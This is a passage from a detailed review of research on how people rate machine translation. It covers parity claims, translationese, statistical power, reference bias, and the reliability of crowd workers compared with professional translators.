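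Low agreement could explain part of the smaller gap. Raters who often choose at random don't produce consistent winners, which pulls all the TrueSkill scores together. If that were the whole explanation, every gap should shrink by about the same proportion. But the gap between Microsoft and Google was 31% smaller for the researchers than for the professionals (3.21 points versus 4.66), while the gap between the human translation and Microsoft was 63% smaller. The researchers seem to have had particular trouble telling a good machine translation from a human one, as the critics would predict. With so few raters, though, one unusual person could have produced this pattern, and Toral and colleagues did not test whether the two groups' gaps differed significantly.

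Both groups saw the same source texts and context, so the experiment varied the type of rater separately from the other two suspected weaknesses. It didn't completely isolate translation training, because all three researchers were native Chinese speakers judging English, while one of the two translators was a native English speaker. A native speaker may notice an unidiomatic phrase more easily, whether or not they translate professionally. The researchers also weren't crowd workers. Toral and colleagues chose people like those who had long rated translations for WMT, and they acknowledge in a footnote that this may have affected the results.

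### Source texts that were already translations

The same experiment also showed that the choice of source text could produce parity. WMT had built its 2017 test set from equal parts Chinese and English news, and had translators put each half into the other language so that the set worked in both directions. About half of the "Chinese" sentences that Microsoft's system translated into English were therefore translations from English. Such text, known as translationese, tends to be simpler and more uniform than original writing. Toral and colleagues compared samples of equal length and found the vocabulary 13% more varied in the Chinese originals.

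Simpler text should be easier for a machine to translate, and the ratings support this. For sentences originally in Chinese, the five raters together placed the human translation significantly ahead of Microsoft's, by 1.94 to 1.20. For sentences originally in English, Microsoft's system was slightly ahead, by 1.06 to 0.77, but the difference wasn't significant.

Toral and colleagues then reanalysed the scores from Microsoft's crowd workers, using a statistical model that allowed for sentence length and for differences between individual sentences and raters. Microsoft's system scored more than 6 points higher on the 100-point scale when the source was translationese than when it was original Chinese, and Google Translate scored more than 10 points higher. The human translation's score hardly changed. When they restricted the model to Chinese originals, the human translation scored higher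 than Microsoft's by a statistically significant margin.

That result complicates the argument about raters. The crowd workers had no professional training and no context, yet their scores contradicted the claim of parity once the translated source texts were removed. They could evidently detect at least part of the difference between the human and machine translations.

### Professionals need the whole document

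Läubli, Sennrich and Volk tested the third suspected weakness, the lack of context, using only professional translators. They recruited through ProZ, an online marketplace for freelance translators, and required at least three years of experience and good client reviews. On average, the translators had worked for 13.7 years and earned $188.75 for rating 55 news stories and 120 single sentences.

All the stories were originally written in Chinese. The translators chose between Microsoft's translation and the professional one, without knowing which was which, or declared a tie. Four of them judged adequacy against the Chinese source. Another four, all native English speakers, judged fluency from the English alone. The researchers scrambled the words of one translation in some of the pairs to catch anyone who wasn't reading.

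| What the translators judged | Preferred machine | Tie | Preferred human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy, single sentences | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% |
| Adequacy, whole stories | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% |
| Fluency, single sentences | 31.7% | 17.3% | 51.0% |
| Fluency, whole stories | 22.0% | 28.5% | 49.5% |

When judging the adequacy of single sentences, the professionals were no better than Microsoft's crowd workers at telling the human translation from the machine's. They chose the machine's version slightly more often, although the difference wasn't significant. When they saw whole stories, they significantly preferred the human translation. One story was about a new app, which the human translator consistently called "WeChat Move the Car". The machine called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move" in different places. Someone who sees only one of those sentences may have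 no reason to object to the name in it.

Professionals judging fluency, who read only the English, preferred the human translation even in single sentences. This surprised Läubli and colleagues, because fluency was supposed to be the strength of neural systems. One explanation they offer is that machine translation tends to stay close to the wording of the source. Native speakers of Chinese, who made up much of the adequacy group, may therefore have found it more acceptable than native speakers of English did. This could also explain some of the difference between the translators and the researchers in Toral and colleagues' experiment, where all the researchers were native speakers of Chinese.

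Since all the raters were professionals, this experiment says nothing directly about whether professionals are better than other people. It does make the argument for them more precise, when it is set beside the other ratings of the same system:

| Raters | Source texts | Context | Human translation significantly better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilingual crowd workers, Microsoft's study | half translationese | none | no |
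| The same crowd workers, reanalysed by Toral and colleagues | Chinese originals | none | yes |
| Professionals, Läubli and colleagues (adequacy) | Chinese originals | none | no |
| Researchers, Toral and colleagues | Chinese originals | neighbouring sentences | no |
| Professionals, Toral and colleagues | Chinese originals | neighbouring sentences | yes |
| Professionals, Läubli and colleagues (adequacy) | Chinese originals | whole story | yes |

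Professionals found a significant difference only when they had some context. The crowd workers found one without context, probably more because of the number of ratings than because of skill, since Läubli and colleagues had only 208 adequacy ratings for single sentences. Only the fourth and fifth rows compare types of rater under the same conditions, and the ratings in those rows come from five people.

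### Were the professionals right?

The larger gap that professionals see between human and machine translations shows that they are better raters only if the human translations really were better by that much. Professionals might simply prefer the way other translators write. In 2020 Läubli and colleagues, a team that included researchers from both 2018 studies, combined the two sets of results and added an error count that addresses this doubt.

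One of them, a native speaker of both Chinese and English, looked for errors in 150 sentences without knowing whether a person or a machine had translated them. The machine had made at least one error in 118 of the sentences and the human translator in 81. Wrong words appeared in 85 of the machine's sentences and 51 of the human's, and word order errors appeared in 17 of the machine's and 1 of the human's. In one example, the machine wrote that the sweet potato had reached China by three main "lines", where the human translator wrote "channels". The professionals' preference for the human translation therefore had a basis in actual errors, at least by one person's count.

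Läubli and colleagues also ordered a second human translation from another company, with extra editing by a native English speaker. The editing made the text smooth but removed some of its content. This version left out part of the meaning in 62 of the 150 sentences, compared with 22 for the first human translation and 34 for the machine. For example, a Chinese story reported that a retailer's executives had recently met with Apple several times. The edited version dropped "recently", and nothing in the English shows that a word is missing.

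Professional translators noticed the omissions. When they compared the two human translations story by story, 64% of their adequacy judgments favoured the first version and 27% the edited one, while the edited version had a slight but non-significant lead in fluency. When they compared whole stories from the edited version and Microsoft's system, they no longer saw a significant difference in adequacy, with 50% of judgments for the human version and 41% for the machine's. This is some of the best evidence for the critics' description of what translators can do, because the professionals marked down fluent, human-written text for missing content. However, Läubli and colleagues showed these pairs only to professionals, so crowd workers might have noticed the omissions too.

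The paper ends with five recommendations for anyone who wants to compare machines with human translators:

1. Choose professional translators as raters.
2. Have them evaluate whole documents instead of single sentences.
3. Ask about fluency as well as adequacy.
4. Don't edit the human translations so heavily for fluency that they lose accuracy.
5. Use source texts that are originals, not translations.

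Of the five recommendations, the first has the weakest evidence. That evidence comes from the same five raters as in Toral and colleagues' 2018 study, so it adds no new comparison between translators and other people. Läubli and colleagues acknowledge that all their results come from a small number of raters, one language direction and one kind of text.

They also mention that in 2019 WMT began to use only original source texts and to show raters the sentences of a document in order, though the raters were still researchers and crowd workers. Under the new rules, these raters scored the human translation from English to Czech significantly higher than the system that had beaten a human translation the year before. The reversal has more than one possible cause, because the texts and the competing systems had also changed, but it occurred without professional raters.

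### "Super-human" translation at WMT 2019

According to the official 2019 results for other language pairs, Facebook's system translated English into German significantly better than a human translator and matched one from English into Russian, and several systems reached parity from German into English. The raters were still not translators. Crowd workers supplied about two thirds of the judgments, and researchers supplied the rest. Fewer than half of the crowd judgments came from workers who had passed the quality checks.

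Toral (2020), in *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation*, had translators and non-translators re-rate Facebook's output in all three directions. The non-translators were native speakers of the target language with at least an advanced command of the source language (C1 on the European scale). That removed the imbalance in native languages that had complicated the 2018 comparison. Both groups ranked translations of 20 news stories, about 300 sentences. For each sentence, they could see the source sentences before and after it, as well as the full source document.

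Toral's evaluation differed from WMT's in its raters, amount of context and rating method, and for German to English it also used no reference. Any difference in results may therefore not be due to the raters. But his two groups of raters did the same task with the same texts, so comparing them varies only the type of rater.

For German to English, there were two human translations. WMT had used one as the reference, and its raters judged both the machine translation and the other human translation against it. The table gives each side's share of the judgments, excluding ties.

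| Comparison | Translators: human / machine | Non-translators: human / machine |
|---|---|---|
| English to German | 36.9% / 34.9% | 36.7% / 42.3% |
| English to Russian | 42.3% / 34.4% | 45.5% / 35.8% |
| German to English, WMT's reference | about 40% / 43% | 22% / 59% |
| German to English, other human translation | about 51% / 35% | 19% / 66% |

For English to German, neither group found a significant difference between the human and machine translations, so neither confirmed the "super-human" result. All three non-translators leaned slightly towards the machine, and their combined result was close to significant (p = 0.06). One translator leaned towards the human version and the other very slightly towards the machine. This fits the critics' prediction that non-translators rate machine output more favourably, but the difference between the groups is small.

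The Russian results don't fit the case for professional translators. Both groups significantly preferred the human translation, the non-translators by a slightly wider margin, so the non-translators' judgments alone would have given equally strong grounds for rejecting the claim of parity. Agreement within each group was also practically the same, with a kappa of 0.239 among four translators and 0.238 between two non-translators. For English to German, kappa was 0.326 among the translators and 0.266 among the non-translators.

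German to English produced by far the largest difference. The translators judged the machine about equal to WMT's reference and clearly worse than the other human translation. The non-translator preferred the machine to both, by a wide and statistically significant margin. Comparing the two human translations directly, the translators preferred the other translation and the non-translator preferred the reference. This reversal of the order is what the critics fear, and the 2018 experiment had not produced it. But only one non-translator rated this direction. Kappa between that person and each of the translators was about 0.11 and 0.13, compared with 0.32 between the translators. This rater judged differently from the professionals, but we can't tell from one person whether others without translation training would have judged the same way.

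The two human translations also suggest how WMT arrived at parity for German to English. By the automatic metric BLEU, the machine's output was much closer to the reference (35.9) than the other human translation was (21.9). Raters who compared translations with that reference may have marked down the better human translation because its wording was different. In that case, WMT's claim resulted from showing raters the reference, and professional translators who worked from it might have made the same mistake.

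Toral concluded that only the claim of parity for English to German held up. His translators and non-translators would have agreed on that and on rejecting the claim for Russian. Their verdicts would have differed only for German to English.

The idea that crowd workers miss subtle errors nevertheless became widely accepted. According to *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025), findings like these led WMT to prioritize professional translators over crowd workers in its later campaigns. By then, a 2021 comparison by Freitag and colleagues, which involved actual crowd workers and many more systems, also supported the case.

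## The case that the task matters more than the rater

Other researchers agree that the claims of human parity were premature, but they blame crowd workers less. They think the rating task misled people through the choice of texts, the number of translations judged, what raters saw beside each one, and what they had to do before giving a score. The 2018 experiment by Läubli, Sennrich and Volk supports them, because even professional translators found no significant difference in adequacy between human and machine translations until they read whole stories. If a poor task can mislead professionals, a better one might let cheaper raters reach the right answer. For example, a rater who must mark every error in "The doctor advised her to stop taking the medicine for the time being" has to check each phrase, and so is more likely to notice the missing "not".

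### Parity from a small sample

Microsoft's claim about Chinese-to-English news seemed to have plenty of data behind it, with at least 1,827 ratings for each system. But as Graham, Haddow and Koehn point out in *Statistical Power and Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation* (2020), the ratings covered only 181 different translations per system, with about nine ratings of each. Nine ratings give a fairly reliable score for one sentence, but they don't make 181 sentences more representative of everything a system might have to translate. The half of the source sentences that were translations from English also affected the result:

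| Source texts | Different translations | Human translation | Microsoft's best system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese originals | 92 | 67.1 | 64.3 |
| Translated from English | 89 | 70.0 | 73.8 |
| Both together | 181 | 68.5 | 69.0 |

Graham and colleagues' test showed that the machine's lead on the translated texts was significant but the human translator's lead on the originals was not. Toral and colleagues had found the human translator's lead significant using a different statistical model.

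With 92 translations, a lack of significance says little. Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a difference of a given size if it exists, and researchers usually want at least 80%. Suppose that system A is slightly better than system B, so that a random translation by A scores lower than a random one by B 47% of the time. If the systems were equally good, the figure would be 50%. With n translations from each system, the standard error of the observed percentage is roughly

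1 / √(6n)

For 55 translations that is 5.5 percentage points. A result counts as significant if it lies about two standard errors from 50%, which here means below 39% or above 61%. Since the true figure is 47%, the test will nearly always miss the difference. For 1,500 translations the standard error is only about 1 point, and anything below 48% is significant. Graham and colleagues calculated the power for many such cases:

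| How often A's translation scores lower | 55 translations | 385 translations | About 1,500 translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47% | 8% | 30% | 81% |
| 44% | 19% | 82% | over 99.9% |
| 40% | 44% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |

An earlier version of the paper, Graham, Haddow and Koehn's *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation* (2019), applies this to Microsoft's data. The human translation scored lower than one of Microsoft's systems for 43.5% of the Chinese originals, a difference that would take about 385 translations to detect reliably. With 92 translations, the formula above gives a power of only about a third.

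The earlier version also examines how translated source texts affected WMT's results in 2017 and 2018. Nearly every system scored higher on them, by an average of 1.7 points for Russian to English and 18 points for English to Latvian. The rankings usually changed little, because all the systems benefited, but for Turkish to English in 2018 Kendall's tau between the rankings on the two halves of the test set was only 0.4.

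Graham and colleagues also criticise the two 2018 studies that had rejected Microsoft's claim. They approve of the switch to Chinese originals and the added context, but object that both studies had raters rank translations, a method WMT had given up partly because judges agreed so little. Toral and colleagues then used TrueSkill, which is designed to produce a ranking from few judgments, so its results may not be comparable with those of a standard significance test. Neither team discusses statistical power, and Läubli, Sennrich and Volk had only 55 documents, whereas WMT would typically have 1,500 segments.

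The criticism about low statistical power weakens those studies' findings of no significant difference, including the one between Microsoft's system and the human translator, because a small sample makes a real difference harder to detect. It casts less doubt on the significant differences that the professionals found, though a small sample can exaggerate their size.

Graham and colleagues then repeated the evaluation on Mechanical Turk. They used only Chinese originals, showed the segments in document order, and collected Direct Assessment scores. Half of the 13,214 ratings came from workers who passed the quality checks. Across roughly 900 different translations from each, the human translator averaged 80.3 and Microsoft's system 76.5, a significant difference. When workers scored whole documents, the human translator again came first, but with only about 110 documents per system the difference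 was not significant, and someone could have mistaken that for parity.

Filtered crowd workers reached the same verdict as the professional translators, which strongly supports the view that the raters weren't the main problem with Microsoft's claim. But the new evaluation differed from Microsoft's in its source texts, sample size, context and workers, so it can't show how much each difference mattered.

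### Whether the reference misleads raters

Reference bias is raters' tendency to score a translation too high when its wording resembles the reference and too low when it doesn't. Suppose the reference is "The doctor advised her not to stop taking the medicine for now". One system writes "Her physician told her to stay on the drug for the time being", which is correct but may score too low because it shares few words with the reference. Another writes "The doctor advised her to stop taking the medicine for now", which reverses the advice but may score too high because it omits only the word "not".

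Fomicheva and Specia (2016), in *Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation*, concluded that the reference translation shown to raters strongly biases their scores. Twenty-five people rated the same 100 Chinese-to-English translations on a five-point scale. Five saw the Chinese source, and the rest worked in four groups of five, each with a different reference. Average agreement (kappa) was 0.197 between people who had the same reference and 0.163 between people who had different ones, so the choice of reference seemed to influence the scores.

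Ma, Graham and colleagues (2017), in *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation*, found mistakes in how Fomicheva and Specia calculated their margins of error. With the mistakes corrected, the margins overlap, and the gap in kappa could be due to chance. The average scores were no clearer, since groups with different references differed by up to 0.76 points, while individuals who shared a reference differed by up to 0.97.

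Ma and colleagues then tested for the bias more directly. Crowd workers compared the 100 translations with an ordinary reference and, in a separate run, with a professional's corrected version of the machine output. The corrected version keeps the machine's wording wherever it is right, so raters have no legitimate differences to penalise. With at least 15 ratings per translation, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.885, and at 0.854 for 70 English-to-Spanish translations. The automatic metric BLEU, which does reward shared wording, correlated with the second set at only 0.399 and 0.588. Each language pair had just one clear exception. In the Spanish one, the system translated "A straightforward man" as "un hombre sencillo" (a simple man), while the reference had "un hombre sincero" (a sincere man). Both are possible translations, but the raters gave the system a low score.

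Evidence from neural systems, however, suggests that seeing a reference translation may bias raters. Bentivogli, Cettolo and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Translation Human Evaluation*, analysed nine neural systems' translations of 603 sentences from TED talks, from Dutch to German and from Romanian to Italian. Bilingual linguists scored the translations once against the source and once against a reference, while professional translators corrected the output. The source-based scores corresponded considerably better to the amount of correction each sentence needed. The reference-based scores corresponded better to the number of words that differed from the reference.

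The corrections also suggest that many of those differences were harmless. Making the Dutch-to-German output match the reference would have taken edits amounting to 66% of the words, but the translators who corrected it changed only about 30%.

The two studies are easier to reconcile if reference bias is small for ordinary machine output. A correlation of 0.885 across translations of very different quality is compatible with a bias of a few points. That could be enough to reverse the order of two strong systems, or to rank a literal machine translation above a freer human one.

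### Listening to translations

*Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality*, a 2025 study, kept the reference but had some crowd workers listen to the translation instead of reading it. The team, which included Castilho, who had argued for professional translators, and Graham, who had developed Direct Assessment for the crowd, suspected that unnatural phrasing is easier to notice in speech.

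One study used ten sets of German-to-English translations from WMT 2022, nine by machines and one by a human translator. Workers on Mechanical Turk, who had to be native speakers of English, saw the reference as text. They then either read the translation or heard a synthetic voice speak it, and scored it from 0 to 100. Only about a fifth of the workers passed the quality checks, 42 of 225 readers and 48 of 242 listeners.

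The ten sets form 45 pairs, and the two groups put 36 of them in the same order, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.6. The system Online-W came first in the readers' ratings and fourth in the listeners', while Online-G came sixth in the readers' and second in the listeners'. The listeners' ratings showed significant differences in 23 pairs, and the readers' in 21. The researchers take this as a sign that listening makes raters more discriminating, but the listeners also supplied about 14% more ratings, which could account for the two extra pairs.

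Listening didn't make the results very repeatable either. When the researchers ran the audio task a second time, the scores correlated only weakly with the first run. They report that this correlation was slightly stronger than the one between the audio and text scores. Without a second run of the text task, it's impossible to say which method is more repeatable.

WMT's crowd workers also compared these translations with a reference in 2022, but their ranking looks almost unrelated to the readers' new ranking, with a Spearman's correlation of about −0.16. WMT's workers placed Lan-Bridge first, while the readers in 2025 placed it ninth. The researchers caution against a direct comparison because WMT had 2,100 ratings per system and they had only about 400. Still, repeating much the same task with another crowd and a smaller sample changed the order far more than switching from text to audio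 did.

Both readers and listeners ranked the human translation last, significantly behind all nine machine translation systems. The researchers attribute this to crowd workers' preference for literal translations and to differences in wording between the human translation and the reference. The experiment can't separate these causes, since every rater was a crowd worker who saw the reference. It does show that having raters listen to the translation instead of reading it didn't solve the problem.

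### Marking errors before scoring

Error Span Annotation (ESA) changes the task more, because raters mark minor and major errors before they give a score. Kocmi and colleagues tested it on WMT 2023 English-to-German translations by 12 systems and one human translator. They also ran a new round of MQM and compared both with WMT's existing MQM ratings. They could compare the rankings on 2,027 segments that all the methods covered.

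| Result | ESA | New MQM round |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of systems in the same order as in WMT's MQM ratings | 94.9% | 94.9% |
| Median time per segment, averaged over annotators | 34 seconds | 49 seconds |
| Segments scored higher than a deliberately damaged copy | 86% | 78% |
| Planted errors that annotators marked | 56% | 76% |

ESA therefore matched WMT's ranking as closely as a second round of MQM did, with four of the 78 pairs in a different order. Plain 0 to 100 scores from WMT's own evaluation matched the ranking clearly less well. Kocmi and colleagues conclude that ESA doesn't require MQM specialists, who earned twice the hourly wage of the other annotators. An ESA segment cost about a third as much as an MQM segment, counting both time and pay.

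The ESA annotators weren't anonymous crowd workers, however. Eight bilingual speakers did the first round and ten translators did a second. All were native speakers of German and were paid a translator's normal wage. When WMT adopted ESA in 2024, it also used professional translators, according to *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025). The ESA experiment shows that raters don't need special training in MQM, but not whether they need a good command of both languages or experience in translation.

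ESA, MQM and the plain scores also came from different people. If the ESA annotators were more careful than WMT's raters, their scores would have been better even without the marking. The planted errors raise further doubt about how the method works. These were random words, as in "He postponed the meeting squirrels tense", and annotators marked only 56% of them. Yet 86% of the damaged copies got a lower score than the original, so in many cases annotators evidently noticed a problem and lowered the score without marking the planted error.

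The two rounds of MQM show how much difference the annotators can make. WMT's specialists marked an average of 3.37 errors per segment, while those in the new round marked 0.53. Kocmi and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the people, although the software and the order of the documents also differed. Yet both groups ranked the systems almost identically. The choice of group would therefore greatly change a list of a system's errors but hardly affect which system someone chose.

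### Judging two translations together

In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) varied the task by having the same three professional translators judge each translation in three ways. They marked its errors using MQM with the translation shown alone, did the same with another system's translation alongside, and chose the better of the two translations without marking errors. All the translators did MQM annotation regularly. The material was news from WMT 2023, with five pairs of translations of similar quality for Chinese to English and five for English to German.

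| Measure | MQM, one translation | MQM, side by side | Choice of the better one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krippendorff's alpha, Chinese to English | 0.218 | 0.251 | 0.238 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, English to German | 0.235 | 0.359 | 0.240 |
| Same error marked in both translations, Chinese to English | 26.8% | 67.5% | |
| Same error marked in both translations, English to German | 45.1% | 78.7% | |

Agreement between translators rose only modestly, but each translator became much more consistent. When translators saw one translation at a time, they often marked a mistake in one system's output but missed the same mistake in another's, which gave the second system an undeserved advantage.

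For Chinese to English, translators also marked more major accuracy errors in the side-by-side view. Part of the increase came from translators moving errors into the accuracy category from others, such as terminology. But when Song and colleagues went through 50 segments from one system, they found many accuracy errors that professional translators had missed, or let pass, when they saw the translation on its own. A second translation can draw attention to a fault that only one of the two contains. The missing "not" in the medicine example, for instance, would be much more obvious next to a version that says "not to stop".

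Nine of the ten pairs came out in the same order in all three tasks, and the choice task reversed the tenth by a margin that wasn't significant. Whether a difference was significant depended more on the task. The translators judged a human translation into German significantly better than GPT-4's in single MQM (p = 0.037) and in the simple choice (p = 0.027), but not in side-by-side MQM (p = 0.412). By the usual definition, the same translators found human parity only in side-by-side MQM.

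Choosing the better translation cost about a third less than MQM, which would make it attractive for less expensive raters. Song and colleagues suggest that side-by-side rating might improve agreement among crowd workers, but they didn't test any. Their translators did the single MQM task in 2023 and the other two in 2024, so some of the improvement may have come from experience.

### Which studies changed only the task

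To find out how much the task matters, researchers need to change it while keeping the raters the same. The studies differ in how closely they did this:

| Study | What changed in the task | Who did the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Graham and colleagues, compared with Microsoft's evaluation | source texts, sample size and context | different crowd workers |
| Kocmi and colleagues | MQM, ESA or a plain score | different people, with different training |
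| Ma and colleagues | ordinary reference or corrected output | crowd workers from the same platform |
| Bentivogli and colleagues | source or reference | bilingual linguists in both cases |
| *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation* | reading or listening | crowd workers from the same platform |
| Song and colleagues | one or two translations, with or without error marking | the same three translators for each text |

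Only Song and colleagues kept the individual raters the same. They found that the task affects which errors professionals mark and whether a difference is significant, but has little effect on the order of systems. Bentivogli and colleagues give good reason to show the source to raters who can read it, which rules out the large pool of people who know only the target language. Ma and colleagues found that the type of reference mattered little to the crowd, and in the audio study the human translator stayed in last place when the translation was presented in a new way.

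None of these studies measured whether a better task narrows the gap between crowd workers and professionals, as it must if it is to make up for using cheaper raters. To find out, researchers would have to give both groups both tasks. If crowd workers overrated a system by 6 points with a plain score but by only 1 point after marking errors, while the professionals' scores stayed the same, the new task would have achieved most of what hiring professionals would. If both groups' scores fell by 5 points instead, the task would have made everyone stricter and the gap would still be 6 points.

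## Do crowd and professional rankings differ on strong systems?

*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag et al., 2021) compared crowd workers with professional translators on a much larger scale than earlier studies had. Unlike the crowd, the professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation. The crowd's overall ranking was close to the professionals' for English to German but hardly agreed with it for Chinese to English.

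### Four sets of ratings for the same translations

The texts were news stories from WMT's 2020 contest, with 1,418 segments from 130 English documents and 2,000 from 155 Chinese ones. For each direction, Freitag and colleagues chose ten translations of the whole test set. People produced three of the German translations and two of the English ones. The rest came from the systems that had done best in WMT's own evaluation, plus a few added for variety. All of these systems predate WMT teams' move to large language models, so the gap between human and machine translation in 2020 is a poor guide to the gap today.

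The researchers already had WMT's ratings, and they collected three new sets.

| Ratings | English to German: raters | Ratings per segment | Chinese to English: raters | Ratings per segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT, 0 to 100 | 115 researchers and translators | 0.47 | 219 crowd workers | 0.86 |
| Crowd SQM, 0 to 6 | 276 crowd workers | 3 | 70 crowd workers | 1 |
| Professional SQM, 0 to 6 | 6 professional translators | 3 | 6 professional translators | 3 |
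| Professional MQM | 6 other professional translators | 3 | 6 other professional translators | 3 |

The two SQM sets allow the cleanest comparison of raters because both groups did the same task, with the source beside the translation. All were native speakers of the target language. The crowd workers had passed a proficiency test, which the researchers don't describe further. The professionals who did the MQM annotation had assessed translation quality before. Different professionals did the SQM rating, so that nobody scored the same translations by both methods.

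WMT's ratings are harder to interpret because both the raters and the task varied with the translation direction. Barrault, Biesialska and colleagues (2020) report in *Findings of the 2020 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT20)* that competing teams supplied most of the raters for translations out of English, while contract translators did a third of the work. These raters compared translations with the source text, whereas the Chinese-to-English crowd compared them with a reference translation. Only a fifth of that crowd passed the quality checks. WMT's German ratings therefore provide no evidence about crowd workers, and its English ratings can't separate the effect of using a crowd from the effect of showing it a reference.

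WMT also rated only some of each system's documents, and the selection differed between systems. Freitag and colleagues found that the machine systems tended to do badly on the same documents, so a system could gain or lose places depending on which documents its raters got.

The professionals had a more balanced design. The researchers rotated the documents through all 20 possible groups of three from the six professionals. Each rater who received a document rated all ten translations of it, in random order and without knowing where they came from. Each MQM annotator worked through about 7,000 segments for German or 10,000 for English.

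MQM cost three times as much as SQM, but SQM cost about the same whether crowd workers or professionals did it. This removed the main practical argument for the crowd, which had been low cost ever since Callison-Burch bought nearly 1,000 judgments for ten dollars.

### Close agreement in one direction and little in the other

These are the results for English to German, with each translation's rank in brackets. A lower MQM score is better.

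| Translation | WMT, standardised | Crowd SQM | Professional SQM | MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-B | 0.569 (1) | 5.31 (1) | 5.16 (1) | 0.75 (1) |
| Human-A | 0.446 (4) | 5.20 (2) | 4.90 (2) | 0.91 (2) |
| Human-P (paraphrase) | 0.299 (10) | 5.04 (5) | 4.32 (3) | 1.41 (3) |
| Tohoku-AIP-NTT | 0.468 (3) | 5.11 (3) | 3.95 (4) | 2.02 (4) |
| OPPO | 0.495 (2) | 5.03 (6) | 3.79 (5) | 2.25 (5) |
| eTranslation | 0.312 (9) | 5.02 (7) | 3.68 (7) | 2.33 (6) |
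| Tencent | 0.386 (6) | 5.06 (4) | 3.77 (6) | 2.35 (7) |
| VolcTrans | 0.326 (7) | 5.00 (8) | 3.65 (8) | 2.45 (8) |
| Online-B | 0.416 (5) | 4.95 (9) | 3.60 (9) | 2.48 (9) |
| Online-A | 0.322 (8) | 4.85 (10) | 3.32 (10) | 2.99 (10) |

For Chinese to English, WMT has no score for Human-A because it served as the reference.

| Translation | WMT, standardised | Crowd SQM | Professional SQM | MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
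| Human-A | – | 5.09 (2) | 4.34 (1) | 3.43 (1) |
| Human-B | −0.029 (9) | 5.03 (7) | 4.29 (2) | 3.62 (2) |
| VolcTrans | 0.102 (1) | 5.04 (5) | 4.03 (3) | 5.03 (3) |
| WeChat | 0.077 (3) | 4.99 (8) | 4.02 (4) | 5.13 (4) |
| Tencent | 0.063 (4) | 5.04 (6) | 3.99 (5) | 5.19 (5) |
| OPPO | 0.051 (7) | 5.07 (4) | 3.99 (5) | 5.20 (6) |
| THUNLP | 0.028 (8) | 5.11 (1) | 3.98 (7) | 5.34 (7) |
| DeepMind | 0.051 (6) | 5.07 (3) | 3.97 (8) | 5.41 (8) |
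| DiDi | 0.089 (2) | 4.91 (9) | 3.95 (9) | 5.48 (9) |
| Online-B | 0.060 (5) | 4.83 (10) | 3.89 (10) | 5.85 (10) |

Ten translations form 45 pairs. For English to German, the crowd put 41 of them in the same order as MQM and reversed four, so Kendall's tau is (41 − 4) / 45, or 0.82. The same calculation from the published ranks gives these values of tau with MQM:

| Ratings | English to German, all ten | Seven machines only | Chinese to English, all ten | Eight machines only |
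|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.00 (nine translations) | 0.29 |
| Crowd SQM | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Professional SQM | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

The near-perfect agreement between the two groups of professionals is a little inflated, because the researchers chose the MQM penalties partly to match the professionals' SQM ranking. This choice has little effect on the crowd's result. Comparing the crowd's SQM ranking directly with the professionals' SQM ranking gives a tau of 0.87 for English to German and 0.22 for Chinese to English.

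For English to German, the crowd workers matched the professionals' order far better than WMT's researchers and translators did. This was probably due to the number and spread of their ratings rather than better judgment. The crowd gave each translation about 4,250 ratings spread over every document, while WMT had about 670 on a varying selection. Freitag and colleagues conclude that crowd evaluations "as conducted by WMT" correlate poorly with MQM, but the poor German result they report for WMT came from researchers and translators, not a crowd. Their own German crowd is still an exception to any broader claim that crowd workers can't rank strong systems.

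### How much of the disagreement is noise

The eight Chinese-to-English systems were very close in quality. The professionals' average SQM scores for them differ by at most 0.14 points on a scale of 0 to 6, so even a good crowd would have trouble putting them in order. Suppose that single SQM ratings of a translation have a standard deviation of 1 point. With one rating for each of the 2,000 segments, the standard error of the difference between two systems is

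1 × √(2/2,000) ≈ 0.03

and a difference needs to be about 0.06 to stand out from the noise. Eight of the crowd's ten scores lie between 4.99 and 5.11, so many of the differences among them are too small to mean anything. The two systems that the crowd placed clearly lower, DiDi and Online-B, are also the two that the professionals placed last.

The professionals' ranking isn't firmly established either. Freitag and colleagues drew 10,000 new test sets at random from their segments and ranked the ten translations on each. Only 39% of the German rankings and 28% of the English ones matched the original order exactly.

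WMT's tau of zero for Chinese to English also looks worse than it is. *Results of the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task* (Mathur, Wei and colleagues, 2020) reports that WMT's significance test separated only the top and the bottom of the 17 translations and left everything between them tied. VolcTrans came top, and the professionals also considered it the best machine. Among the eight systems in the table, WMT's crowd put 18 pairs in the same order as MQM and 10 in the opposite order. The other eight reversals, which bring tau down to zero, all involve Human-B, which the crowd ranked below all eight machines and the professionals ranked above them.

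Reference bias may not fully explain that low position, because the SQM crowd saw the Chinese source and no reference and still placed Human-B seventh, behind five machines.

### The gap that the crowd didn't see

The two groups disagree most about how far human translations are ahead of machine translations, and here noise is a poor explanation.

| Difference in SQM points | Crowd | Professionals |
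|---|---|---|
| English to German: Human-A over the best machine | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| English to German: best machine over the weakest | 0.26 | 0.63 |
| Chinese to English: average human over average machine | 0.05 | 0.34 |
| Chinese to English: best machine over the weakest | 0.28 | 0.14 |

The German crowd's gap between Human-A and the best machine was about a tenth of the professionals' gap, while its gap between the best and worst machines was about two fifths of theirs. The Chinese-to-English crowd spread the machines out more widely than the professionals did but rated human and machine translations almost the same. Using only a small part of the rating scale would have shrunk all of a crowd's differences by about the same factor, so that habit alone doesn't explain either result.

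This pattern comes mainly from the crowd's generous scores for machines. The German crowd gave the seven machines an average of 5.00, compared with 3.68 from the professionals. On the SQM scale, a 4 means a translation keeps most of the meaning, so the average machine fell just below that level for the professionals and well above it for the crowd. The two groups' averages for Human-A and Human-B were much closer, at 5.26 and 5.03.

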